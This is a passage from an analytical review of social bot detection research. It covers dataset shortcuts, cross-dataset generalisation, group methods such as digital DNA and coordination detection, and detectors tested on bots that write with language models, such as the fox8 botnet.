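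A high score on this dataset does not show that the social spambots were easy to spot. BotOrNot's recall of 21% on the Rome bots would be the same with any other group of humans. Neither BotOrNot nor the human contributors had learned from the dataset, so they could not have picked up the shortcut. The shortcut would also have been useless on Twitter, because most people have never tweeted about an earthquake.

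The discovery matters more for classifiers that later trained on the dataset. The text-only classifier of 2020 found nearly all the Rome bots, but it may have done so by learning that the humans wrote "earthquake" or that the bots often tweeted in Italian, rather than by finding a more general difference between the bots' tweets and people's. The leave-one-botnet-out results are more reliable because Echeverría and colleagues took their human accounts from a different source. That sample is also biased, though, because it includes only accounts that somebody chose to follow.

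### When more training data makes a detector worse

If each dataset has its own quirks, combining many might cancel the quirks out. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues tested this idea in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*. They first trained random forests on single datasets, using 20 profile features, and tested each one on the other datasets. No dataset produced a classifier that worked well on all the others.

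Some AUC scores fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Suppose that in one dataset the bots tweet constantly and the humans rarely, while in another the bots are fake followers that hardly tweet and the humans tweet a lot. A classifier trained on the first dataset will rate the humans in the second as more bot-like than the bots. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues also suggest that annotators in different projects applied different standards, and that 20 features may be too few to resolve the contradictions.

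A dataset that is easy to classify is not necessarily good to train on. For each dataset, the researchers measured how well classifiers trained on other datasets performed on it, and how well a classifier trained on it performed on the others. The correlation between the two was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

They then looked for the best combination of training datasets from a pool of eight. Of the 255 possible combinations, eight contained only bots or only humans, which left 247. They trained a random forest on each of these and ranked the forests on six tests: AUC on four datasets outside the training data, AUC in cross-validation, and agreement with Botometer on 100,000 random accounts. They chose the forest with the lowest product of its six ranks. Its training data consisted of five datasets and excluded the honeypot bots, the pornographic bots and one collection of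 purchased fake followers.

| AUC on | All eight datasets | Best five datasets | Botometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified people | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Accounts from the 2018 US midterms | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Accounts labelled by Gilani and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Accounts that retweeted in Italian | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Cross-validation | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

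The detector trained on three fewer datasets did better on every test. But these figures are somewhat too favourable, because the researchers used the four outside datasets to choose this detector from 247 candidates. Its top rank will be partly due to luck, and measuring how much would require a fifth dataset that played no part in the choice. The gains were also small on the two hand-labelled datasets, where there was most room for improvement.

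Even the winner did clearly worse on datasets from outside its training data than in cross-validation. Its recall fell from 0.93 to 0.68 and its F-measure from 0.94 to 0.77, although the threshold was chosen to suit the outside datasets.

### A procedure for testing detectors

According to Cresci's 2020 survey, a detector has to generalise to other types of bot and to later versions of existing bots, since operators change them over time. Most studies test a detector on one type of bot from one period, so its performance on other types and later versions is unknown. Cresci recommends leave-one-botnet-out tests to measure performance on other types, and simulated variants of existing bots to measure performance on later versions.

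A later dataset usually differs from the training data in both its date and the types of bot it contains. If recall falls from 90% to 50%, we can't tell whether the bots changed or whether the new dataset contains a type that had existed all along. Results for the same type at different dates, and for different types at the same date, help separate these explanations, but few datasets allow this.

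A reasonable test would go as follows.

1. Define "bot" and choose the threshold before looking at the test accounts. For the winning model in the data-selection study, the best threshold was 0.48 in cross-validation and 0.32 on the outside datasets. Somebody who applies a detector to unlabelled accounts has no way to make that adjustment.

2. Remove features that reveal how researchers collected or labelled the accounts, such as ID numbers, creation dates or verification badges. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues left out account age for this reason and found that including it reduced accuracy. They also marked the people in their dataset of verified users as unverified.

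3. Hold out whole types of bot and whole datasets, and check for accounts that appear in the training data under another dataset's name. This is impossible for a detector that is only available ready-made. Akhtar, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2024), in *BotSSCL*, could not include Botometer in their test of generalisation because it had already trained on both of their datasets.

4. Train on accounts collected before a certain date and test on accounts collected after it. The date of publication is a poor guide, because the accounts in a dataset are often several years older. The profile data should also date from the same time as the label. Archived tweets are useful here, since each tweet collected from Twitter came with a copy of the user's profile at that moment.

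5. Run trivial baselines on the same split. These should include giving every account the more common label, the best single question and a tree with up to four questions. If a complicated detector barely beats them, either the task is easy or the data contain a shortcut. Testing the same simple rules on other datasets will help decide which.

6. Report recall for each type of bot. Suppose a detector finds 95% of 900 fake followers and 10% of 100 political bots. Overall recall is 86.5%, which hides the fact that the detector is nearly useless against the political bots.

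7. Report false alarms separately for several groups of known humans. People who passed a CAPTCHA, people who answered a question and people whom the researchers know personally all have different biases. The groups must also be large enough. If a detector flags none of 300 people, its true false alarm rate could still be about 1%.

8. Repeat the training with different random starting points, then apply the detector to new accounts and check a sample of its labels by hand.

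Cresci and colleagues recommend several of these steps, including testing on different kinds of bot, trying more than one threshold and checking labels by hand. They also warn against testing on unusual human accounts. Social media teams often run public figures' accounts, for example, so we cannot use errors on those accounts to judge how well a detector classifies ordinary users.

### How do recent detectors do on unseen datasets?

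Akhtar and colleagues tested their detector on the hand-labelled Varol and Gilani datasets from 2017. The detector first learns patterns from accounts without using their labels, which is meant to keep it from memorising a particular dataset. Its F-measure was 77% on one dataset and 79% on the other when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but fell to 68% and 67% when it was trained on one and tested on the other. BotHunter, an older random forest, fell further, from 61% to 51% and from 70% to 47%.

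The labels in this test were out of date. Akhtar and colleagues collected new profile data for the accounts in March 2023, about six years after the datasets were published, and 836 of the 5,225 accounts were missing or had contradictory labels. The remaining bots were those Twitter had not removed, and some accounts may have changed hands.

Qiao and colleagues ran a more demanding test, because both the datasets and the period were new to their detector. The detector's result on Fox-2023 was more striking, but its result on TwiBot-20 can be compared with those of more methods.

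| Detector | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, given instructions but no training examples | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, given instructions but no training examples | 57.4% |
| AdaBot, designed to adapt to new datasets | 64.4% |
| Five graph-based detectors trained on the 2015 dataset | 56.1% to 69.9% |
| Small neural network using profile data | 71.3% |
| Language model trained on the written descriptions of accounts | 77.4% |
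| Full method of Qiao and colleagues | 79.8% |

The results of the graph-based detectors, which learn from the links between accounts, depended heavily on the random starting point. Their standard deviations over repeated runs ranged from 7 to 17 percentage points, so any of them could have looked good or bad in a single run. The full method varied by only 0.2 points, but it had trained on 13 datasets and the graph-based detectors on one, so the comparison is uneven.

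The paper's table also contains an error. It lists a macro-F1 of 74.2% for AdaBot, which is higher than the listed accuracy, and this is impossible with two classes. The figure may be the F-measure for bots alone.

An accuracy of 79.8% on an unseen dataset is good for this field, but it is slightly below the 82% that Hays and colleagues reached on TwiBot-20 by checking only whether an account was verified. Their rule had the advantage of being learned from TwiBot-20 itself, and the two teams may not have tested on the same accounts. But the new detector could have learned a similar rule from its own training data. Two of its 13 training datasets consist entirely of verified people, and Qiao and colleagues mention verification status as an example of the profile data their method turns into text. Repeating the test with verification status removed would show whether the detector relies on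 it.

Some methods described as generalising to new datasets have an easier task because they use the new accounts during training, though not their labels. *BotTrans* (2025) describes a detector of this kind, which learns from several labelled networks of accounts and adapts to a new one. The researchers tested it on combinations of three Twitter datasets, TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 and MGTAB. This setup is realistic for a researcher who has already collected the accounts to be judged, but it does not test how well a finished detector would identify bots that appear later.

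### What data are left for testing?

In early 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its programming interface on 9 February, according to Popular Science's *Twitter’s latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts*. Allem (2023), in *One scientist breaks down how Twitter’s decision to start charging money*, warned of "a loss of knowledge for the world". The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* reported that the company told academics it was looking for new ways to serve them, but then cut off users who did not pay.

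Botometer depended on this access, so it could not continue as before. In June 2024 its developers released Botometer X, which returns stored scores. According to the documentation for OSoMe's *botometer*, the software package for using the service, these scores rest on data collected before June 2023. They come from the data-selection study's lighter model, which uses only profile data. Users can also calculate new scores from data they supply, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*. To score an account created in 2025, a user must therefore get its data some other way and rely on a model published in 2020.

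Researchers mostly still use old datasets. *MAG-Bot* (August 2026) and *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (October 2026) both rely on TwiBot-22. Even the old datasets can be hard to get. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* reports that the application for the labelled version of TwiBot-20 could not be completed in time. The study instead used a public sample of 100 unlabelled accounts, which is not enough to measure accuracy.

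#### TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22

TwiBot-20 covers about 229,000 accounts, but Hays and colleagues list only 8,278 labelled ones. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) reports that five Twitter users judged each account. TwiBot-22 has a million accounts and also records tweets, lists and hashtags, with 14 kinds of link between them. *MSM-BD* (2025) lists 860,057 of its accounts as human and 139,943 as bots, so a classifier that labels every account human would be 86% accurate.

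The labels in TwiBot-22 are a more serious problem. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), the dataset's creators used a program called Snorkel to merge eight hand-made labelling rules and the output of seven classifiers into one label per account. The same study reports that these labels were 10.5% more accurate than those of TwiBot-20. But a detector tested on TwiBot-22 is partly scored on how well it agrees with older detectors. If all seven classifiers mistook a certain kind of bot for humans, a new detector that recognised it would probably be marked wrong.

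Researchers also select from TwiBot-22 in different ways. *Improving Fake Profile Detection* uses a sample of 30,000 accounts, half of them bots, and keeps only those with complete profile data and an accessible profile picture. The sampling removed many of the links between accounts. It also changed what an accuracy of 86% would mean, because a classifier that labels every account human would score about 86% on the full dataset but only 50% on this sample.

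#### Data from other platforms

Most public bot datasets still come from Twitter, as *BotTrans* notes, but *Bots into the Fediverse* describes a classifier for accounts on Twitter, Mastodon and Bluesky. It uses profile data and the text of posts, and sorted accounts into four classes with 97.4% accuracy. A score like this needs the same checks as older scores, including a test on a platform left out of training.

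*FISSION* (2026) uses data from English Wikipedia, where public investigations identify sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that someone runs while pretending to be a different person. Sockpuppets may not be automated, so the data can test methods for finding deceptive accounts but not, strictly speaking, bots. In the 2015 Twitter dataset, a detector can use the number of recorded actions as a shortcut, because the median human has 864 and the median bot has 23. The Wikipedia data avoids this shortcut, since the medians are 22 edits for ordinary accounts and 33 for sockpuppets.

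The Wikipedia data also show how much a simple filter can change a test. Sockpuppets make up 4% of all accounts, but 41% of those with at least ten edits. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the sockpuppets and wrongly flags 5% of the other accounts in both sets. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are sockpuppets, would be about 93% among the accounts with at least ten edits but only 43% among all accounts.

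## Does comparing accounts with one another reveal more?

Comparing accounts can expose bots that look ordinary on their own, because accounts that serve the same purpose tend to do the same things, in the same order or at the same time. In the 2017 benchmark, two methods of this kind found nearly all the Rome bots, most of which the single-account classifiers had missed. The two methods did no better overall than BotOrNot on the Amazon bots.

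These methods detect similarity between accounts, but people who act together, such as fans and activists, produce it too. Operators can also make their bots less similar, and language models make this easy. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested five detectors on campaigns written by a language model. Rewording the posts defeated the detector that searched for identical text. A detector that compared the meaning of posts still found the busy campaigns, but had trouble with those that posted their message once a day.

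### Why bots stand out beside their fellows

On its own, a Rome bot that retweeted the candidate within a few minutes looked like a keen supporter. Suppose a real supporter has a one in ten chance of retweeting a given tweet that fast. If supporters act independently, the chance that 20 particular supporters all retweet it that fast is one in 10²⁰.

An operator can give every bot a different name, photograph and biography, but the bots still have to promote the same thing. Cresci argues that a group of bots therefore leaves more traces than a single sophisticated one. Comparing accounts can reveal these traces even if the bots don't follow one another or interact.

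The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that accounts act independently. Real supporters see the same tweet at about the same time and react to the same news, so they resemble one another more than chance would predict. A detector therefore has to estimate how alike people normally are before it can identify accounts that are unusually alike.

Most group methods are unsupervised. They look for clusters of similar accounts without learning from labelled examples, so they can in principle find a new type of bot before anybody has labelled one. Cresci sorted 236 detectors published since 2010 and found that new group detectors first outnumbered new detectors of individual accounts in 2018. That count reflects where researchers put their effort and is weak evidence of which approach works better.

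### Digital DNA

The group method that did best on the Rome bots treats an account's history as a string of letters, which Cresci and colleagues call "digital DNA". In its simplest form, A stands for an ordinary post, C for a reply and T for a retweet. An account that posts, retweets three times, replies and posts again becomes ATTTCA. The string records the order of the actions but not their timing or wording.

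The method then finds the longest substring, or unbroken run of letters, that at least *k* accounts share. For example, three bots might have the strings ATTTCA, CTTTCT and TTTCAA, and a human might have the string ACATCT.

| At least *k* accounts | Longest shared substring | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | TTTCA | 5 |
| 3 | TTTC | 4 |
| 4 | TC | 2 |

The length can only stay the same or shrink as *k* grows. Here it falls slowly while the group contains only bots, then halves when the group has to include the human. The method finds the steepest drop and labels the accounts before that drop as bots.

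Four short strings could produce such a drop by chance, but real strings are much longer, with up to 3,200 letters, the most that Twitter would supply for one account. When Cresci and colleagues mixed the Rome bots with a similar number of genuine accounts, about 980 accounts shared a run of around 400 actions before the shared length dropped sharply. In the mixture with the Amazon bots, about 400 accounts shared a run of around 1,750 actions. Among genuine accounts alone, the shared length shrank rapidly as the group grew.

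The results depend heavily on the choice of letters. The team also tried an alphabet based on content, with separate letters for tweets containing links, hashtags, mentions or pictures, but with it the Amazon bots looked no more alike than people did. The researchers learned this by comparing known bots with known humans, and then tested the better alphabet on the same accounts. Someone with unlabelled accounts would have had to guess which alphabet to use.

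The method also requires the shared sequence to be unbroken. If a bot inserts one ordinary post into TTTC and produces TTATC, the longest substring the two versions share has only two letters. An operator who knew about the method could scatter random actions through each bot's history to shorten these matches.

### The group methods in the 2017 benchmark

The 2017 benchmark compared digital DNA with two other unsupervised methods on sets with roughly equal numbers of bots and genuine accounts.

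| Method | Rome bots found | Genuine accounts flagged | F-measure | Amazon bots found | Genuine accounts flagged | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | 97% | 2% | 0.977 | 86% | 0% | 0.923 |
| Graph clustering, modified | 94% | 6% | 0.944 | 93% | 9% | 0.923 |
| Clustering mostly by content | 36% | 30% | 0.435 | 31% | 35% | 0.370 |

The content-based method also needed no labels, but it failed badly. On the Amazon set, it flagged a larger share of the people than of the bots. Of its 126 features, 95 described the text of tweets, and Cresci and colleagues point out that social spambots tweeted much the same things as people. Doing without labels does not help if the method compares accounts on features that are similar in bots and people.

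The graph method compares how accounts use links, hashtags, mentions and retweets, connects the accounts according to how similar they are, and searches the resulting network for clusters. In its original form, it put every account, bot or human, into a single cluster. Changing the settings did not help, so the researchers replaced the clustering algorithm. The good scores in the table come from this modified version. Someone using the original version on unlabelled accounts would have seen one big cluster and might have concluded that there was no botnet.

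The benchmark also favoured methods that look for similarity between accounts. The team had labelled the social spambots by comparing their timelines, so it may have missed bots that behaved unlike the rest. The genuine accounts belonged to people with no common cause, which made them easier to tell from bots than the accounts of a fan club or a party's volunteers would have been.

Even so, the group methods had no overall advantage on the Amazon bots. On an even mix of bots and people, BotOrNot's results would give an F-measure of about 0.935. Digital DNA missed more bots, 66 out of 464, but flagged no people, so it would be the better choice for avoiding false accusations.

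### Retweet times alone

Another group method uses only the timing of retweets. In *RTbust*, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019) collected all ten million retweets in Italian from two weeks of June 2018. For each account, they plotted the time of every retweet against the time of the original tweet. Most people's retweets followed the original after a short, irregular delay. Some suspicious accounts retweeted almost everything within seconds, while others retweeted in sessions of equal length with equal pauses between them.

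The detector finds such patterns without a prior description of them. A neural network learns to compress each account's retweet history into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the history. A clustering algorithm then searches for dense groups of accounts with similar numbers. The method relies on people being too varied to form such groups, so it treats accounts outside them as human.

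RTbust had an F-measure of 0.87 on about 1,000 hand-labelled accounts, compared with at most 0.76 for its competitors. Labelling every account a bot would have scored about 0.68. The annotators of these accounts, the Italian retweeters, had also looked at retweet timing, so RTbust's score is probably a little too high. Its search of the full dataset is more impressive because it found two active, previously unknown botnets with hundreds of accounts.

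#### The cost of comparing everyone

A classifier like Botometer can assess an account from that account's own data, but a group method also needs data on the other accounts in its group, which aren't known in advance.

The number of possible pairs among *n* accounts is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. After filtering, Mazza and colleagues had 63,762 accounts, which makes about two billion pairs. Digital DNA avoids comparing every pair by using a bioinformatics algorithm that finds shared substrings in time proportional to the total length of the strings, but it still needs every account's timeline.

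Incomplete data affect comparisons between accounts more than they affect counts. If a researcher has a random tenth of all retweets, and two bots retweeted the same post, the chance that the sample includes both retweets is only 1%. Mazza and colleagues used a premium search service because Twitter's standard one did not guarantee complete results. Data on this scale became much harder to get after Twitter ended free access.

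Researchers often reduce the computation needed to compare accounts by looking only at the most active users, according to *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers. RTbust's filter removed accounts that averaged fewer than two retweets a day or more than 50. But an operator with many accounts can avoid being analyzed by keeping each one below the minimum activity level.

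### How much similarity is suspicious?

Much of this research is now called coordination detection. Facebook encouraged the change in 2018 by introducing the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for accounts that work together to deceive others about their identity or purpose. In the usual method, as Mannocci and colleagues describe it, researchers start with a list of users and connect any two who did the same thing, such as retweeting the same post or sharing the same link. They weight each connection, often counting rare items more heavily, because two accounts that share an obscure link are more suspicious than two that share the day's top story. They then remove the weak connections and look for clusters in what is left.

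Which accounts appear coordinated depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. Some studies count only actions within a second of each other, while others allow a week. Mannocci and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of coordination and no well-defined null model, a statistical description of how similar uncoordinated users would be. Without such a model, researchers can't tell how often a given threshold will flag people who merely share an interest.

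In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid a single similarity cut-off. They collected 11 million tweets by 1.2 million users, built a network of similar users, and raised the required similarity in small steps, searching for communities at each step. This method shows how strongly each community is coordinated, but anyone who wants to remove accounts must still decide how much coordination is too much.

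Cresci's survey describes two kinds of error that remained unsolved in 2020. Small groups of loosely coordinated bots may leave too few traces to detect, and highly coordinated people may look automated. Lowering the detection threshold catches more of these bots but also wrongly flags more of these people.

Fans and activists, the usual examples of coordinated people, share hashtags, retweet the same leaders and sometimes agree on a time to post. Nizzoli and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Vargas, Emami and Traynor, in which network measures that had seemed to detect deceptive campaigns could not distinguish those campaigns from activists and fandoms. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, a 2025 paper, likewise reports good results for detecting coordination but limited results for separating authentic from inauthentic coordination.

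Platforms have trouble with this distinction too. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa without planning to attend. Mannocci and colleagues report that Facebook's head of security would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, since the campaign did not use fake accounts or set out to mislead Facebook's users. A network of shared actions does not show whether accounts are fake or whether the people running them intend to mislead other users.

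### Coordinated accounts need not be automated

Finding coordination is a different task from finding automation, because paid workers can run a coordinated campaign by hand and a bot can work alone. Mazza and colleagues found that the accounts with the most retweets per day in their data were openly automated but did not act together. If a bot poses as a person and works alone, a group method has no similar accounts to compare it with.

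Several studies have looked up the bot scores of coordinated accounts to see how far coordination and automation overlap. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) reports that coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high scores, but that in two of three cases most of them had low, human-like scores. Nizzoli and colleagues, who studied the British election, concluded that coordination and automation are "orthogonal concepts", meaning that each can vary independently. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) examined accounts that tweeted about COVID-19 research and found no significant difference between the scores of coordinated accounts and those of other accounts.

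This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a low bot score can mean either that the account is human or that the classifier missed a bot. The Rome bots were both coordinated and automated, yet BotOrNot classified most of them as human. A researcher relying on those scores would have concluded that the campaign was mostly the work of people. High scores can mislead as well. In the COVID-19 study, many of the highest-scoring accounts were openly automated, and 18% of those in the top 1% had names containing words such as "bot" or "preprint".

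The distinction between coordination and automation is still sound, since activists do coordinate by hand. But a classifier can't measure how many coordinated accounts are automated if it may miss the bots among them. Mannocci and colleagues report that researchers also commonly use bot scores to judge whether a coordinated group is inauthentic, and the same errors affect those judgments.

### Does it still work when a language model varies the posts?

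Accounts run by a language model may still resemble one another, even though the model can write a different version of the same message for each. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network in which ten agents run by a language model promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents. Nobody told the ten how to coordinate. When the agents were given their teammates' identities, their posts became more alike, they interacted more with one another, and they re-shared the same content more consistently. The effect was nearly as strong as when they regularly discussed and voted on a strategy.

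Group detectors look for these traces, but Orlando and colleagues did not test a detector or ask the agents to avoid one.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors on real data from Telegram, where channels broadcast messages to subscribers and forward one another's posts. They took up to 195 real channels active in the summer of 2025 and added invented campaigns of five, ten or 20 channels. A language model wrote everything the added channels posted: ten ordinary messages a day as cover, and either one or four messages that pushed the campaign's story. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels were part of them.

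Each detector had a type of campaign it caught easily and a change that weakened it. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| The detector looks for | Easy campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | perfect | Reworded posts | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| The same links | Posts share a link | perfect | No link | no use |
| Simultaneous posts | Posts within five minutes | 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42 to 0.54 |
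| Similar wording | Reworded story with distinctive names | 0.86 to 0.93 | Reworded vague rumour | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day, vague rumour | 0.87 to 0.94 |

The first three detectors are the traditional ones, and an operator with a language model can avoid them with almost no effort. The last one uses a separate model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It found every campaign with four posts a day, including those that mixed the two languages.

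Despite an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 for the quiet campaigns, the detector was of little practical use. On average, at most one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the harder of the two campaigns, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With 195 real channels, that would be about 32 false alarms for eight correct detections.

#### Why quiet campaigns are hard to find

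The scoring formula explains much of this. For two channels *i* and *j*, the detector counts the pairs of posts with similar meanings, *c*, and divides by a measure of how much the channels post:

strength of the link = *c* / √(*n*ᵢ × *n*ⱼ)

Here *n* is the number of original posts by each channel. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links.

A channel with four campaign posts a day publishes 28 campaign posts and 70 cover posts a week, or 98 in total. If each campaign post matches one post by every other campaign channel, and the cover posts match nothing, each link has a strength of 28/98, or 0.29, and the channel's score is about 1.43. With one campaign post a day, the strength falls to 7/77, or 0.09, and the score to about 0.45.

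Real channels also resemble one another, because they report the same events. Over one week, the real channels measured had a median similarity score of 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. The busy campaign scored well above that. The quiet one scored among the most similar tenth of real channels, many of which simply relay the same news agencies.

An operator can therefore hide by posting less. But to spread the message as often as before, the quiet campaign would need four times as many channels, which would give a detector more to compare. Antonakaki and Ioannidis varied the size of the busy campaigns but did not report a quiet campaign with many channels, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

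Real operators may do better or worse than these campaigns. The added channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use old accounts. Real operators can also adapt once they notice a detector has found them. The test concerned only coordination, not automation, since people could run such channels themselves and use a language model only for the writing.

#### When ordinary posts also come from a model

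The detector that compared meanings recognised a reworded campaign perfectly among real channels. When the researchers repeated part of the test in a simulation, in which a language model also wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels, the detector's AUC fell to about 0.6.

The campaign channels published more cover posts in this version, about 45 a day instead of ten, which diluted their campaign posts. But the main reason was that the simulated background channels made the whole network look like one campaign to the detector. They all reacted to the same headlines in the style of the same model, and their median score was 6.1, about 40 times that of the real channels.

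Real users who write with language models would choose different models and give them different instructions, so the effect outside a simulation would probably be much smaller. It would still help the operator, because group detection depends on people being more varied than bots.

When ordinary channels in the simulation could see the campaign's posts, some began to repeat its claims in their own words. Better measures of similarity can't distinguish these channels from the campaign's own. In each run with the reworded campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 64 to 66 ordinary channels, 11 of which had picked up the story this way. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that telling the two groups apart will take other evidence, such as each account's history and who repeated whom.

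## How well are bots that use language models detected?

Language models are probably the technology most likely to make bots resemble people, because they can give every bot its own style, answer strangers sensibly and avoid posting the same sentence twice. In 2023, Botometer recognised almost none of the 1,140 accounts in fox8, a Twitter botnet that appeared to write with ChatGPT.

Later detectors have recognised the same accounts almost perfectly, including one that uses only the text of posts and was not trained on fox8. The bots therefore differed from people in ways that Botometer did not measure or had not learned. But most of this evidence comes from one carelessly run botnet, and the other commonly used dataset contains simulated bots that no person replied to.

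### The fox8 botnet

ChatGPT used to refuse some requests with a stock reply containing the words "as an AI language model". Bot operators who post a model's output unchecked sometimes publish such a refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters appeared to be people sharing ChatGPT's output. Many of the others linked to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The 1,140 accounts that linked to these websites became known as fox8, after one of the sites.

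The bots mainly promoted cryptocurrency. They had 74 followers and 150 tweets on average, posted stolen selfies, and mixed original tweets with replies and retweets. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites. They were designed much like the 2017 social spambots, but used a language model to write their posts.

Yang and Menczer, both from the Botometer team, ran Botometer on the fox8 bots. With a threshold in the middle of the scale, recall was close to zero for the overall score and for every specialised subscore. That is lower than the 8% of genuine accounts that Botometer's predecessor flagged in 2017, so by that standard Botometer did worse than chance at telling these bots from people. The paper has no Botometer scores for a comparison group of people, so the size of the difference is unknown.

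The bots were easier to recognise as a group. A pair of bots was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair of the other accounts that had posted the phrase. The bots' mix of tweets, replies and retweets also varied much less than people's.

#### Programs that look for machine-written text

Yang and Menczer then tried two programs designed to recognise text from language models. GPTZero gave scores near zero to all the tweets, even the refusals. OpenAI's own classifier scored the refusals high, but its scores for the bots' other tweets were spread over the whole range.

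Averaging OpenAI's score over all of an account's tweets worked better. On a scale from 0 to 100, the bots averaged 57.7 and a comparison group of people averaged 48.6. The best threshold gave an F-measure of 0.84, though the researchers chose it using the same accounts they tested it on.

That threshold then flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41%. Only a few of the 250 accounts with the highest scores looked suspicious on inspection. Many had just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored both "thank you" and "amen" above 60. A method can evidently reach an F-measure of 0.84 on a dataset that is half bots and still be useless for finding bots on a real platform.

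### Two datasets and their human accounts

Researchers now use the fox8-23 dataset, which combines the fox8 bots with 1,140 human accounts. The human accounts came in equal numbers from four older datasets, including those hand-labelled by Varol and colleagues and by Gilani and colleagues. Their tweets date from years before ChatGPT, so they are very unlikely to contain text from a modern language model. But the bots and the people therefore tweeted in different years, and largely about different things. A classifier trained on part of fox8-23 could learn to tell them apart by the year or by an interest in cryptocurrency.

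The old human accounts may also appear in other detectors' training data. The method of Qiao, Tang and colleagues, which was 96.4% accurate on what appears to be the same dataset, may well have been trained on some of them. It must still have detected most of the bots, because its recall would be about 93% even if every error were a missed bot.

The second dataset, BotSim-24, comes from *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024). It contains 1,907 human accounts, belonging to Reddit users who took part in six news communities between June 2023 and June 2024, and 1,000 simulated bots run by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each bot had a name, a biography and personal interests. The bots were assigned to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and American politics, while also joining in ordinary discussions. The model wrote their posts and chose which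 messages to answer, and the researchers used statistics from real users to make the bots' activity look human. The bots posted in a copy of Reddit, so no real users saw their posts.

Qiao, Li and colleagues trained and tested existing types of detector on BotSim-24 and on older datasets. The table shows the detectors' accuracy on BotSim-24 and TwiBot-20.

| Detector | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
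| Random forest using numbers from the profile and activity | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Neural network that reads only text | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Neural network that uses text and profile | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| BotRGCN, which also uses links between accounts | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Same label for every account | 56% | 66% |

The text-only network did worse on BotSim-24 than a rule that labels every account human, but BotRGCN did slightly better on BotSim-24 than on TwiBot-20. This might mean that a language model can imitate people's writing but not their relationships.

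The researchers give a simpler explanation. They had collected the human conversations beforehand, so bots could reply to people but people could never reply to bots. A detector that uses the links can look for accounts that no human has answered, but on a real platform, a bot that writes well will get replies. When the researchers reversed some links at random to imitate people replying to bots, two such detectors performed worse. Their performance recovered when the researchers reversed many more links, probably because this created a new artificial pattern.

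### What does an accuracy of 98% mean?

In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest scores on both datasets. Their detector uses three kinds of information. GPT-2, a small language model, processes the text of the profile. A standard program compresses the account's digital DNA, the string of letters that records its actions; a repetitive string shrinks more, which is a sign of automation. Two programs estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote each post. A neural network then combines these results to label the account.

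The table compares its accuracy with that of some of the older detectors in the same test.

| Detector | fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| CACL, which uses links and communities | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| BotRGCN, second version | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| Recurrent network of Arin and Kutlu | 96.3% | 81.5% |
| BotMoE, which combines profile, text and links | 93.2% | 66.3% |
| LMBot, based on a language model | 89.7% | 48.5% |
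| Compressed digital DNA | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| BotDGT, which follows links over time | 55.8% | 84.2% |
| BotRuler, based on fixed rules | 54.2% | 50.0% |

The top detectors perform almost equally well. From the published precision and recall, we calculate that TRACE-Bot misclassified seven of 456 accounts from fox8-23 and ten of 400 from BotSim-24. CACL misclassified two more on each dataset.

The older detectors' scores on BotSim-24 also vary widely between studies. BotRGCN reached 89.9% in the study that introduced the dataset, but none of the three versions tested here scored above 70%.

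Several designs older than TRACE-Bot recognised the fox8 accounts well, so writing with ChatGPT did not make these accounts indistinguishable from people's. Botometer's failure on them in 2023 was therefore much like the failure on the Talnts bots, which a classifier missed almost entirely until it had seen a few examples.

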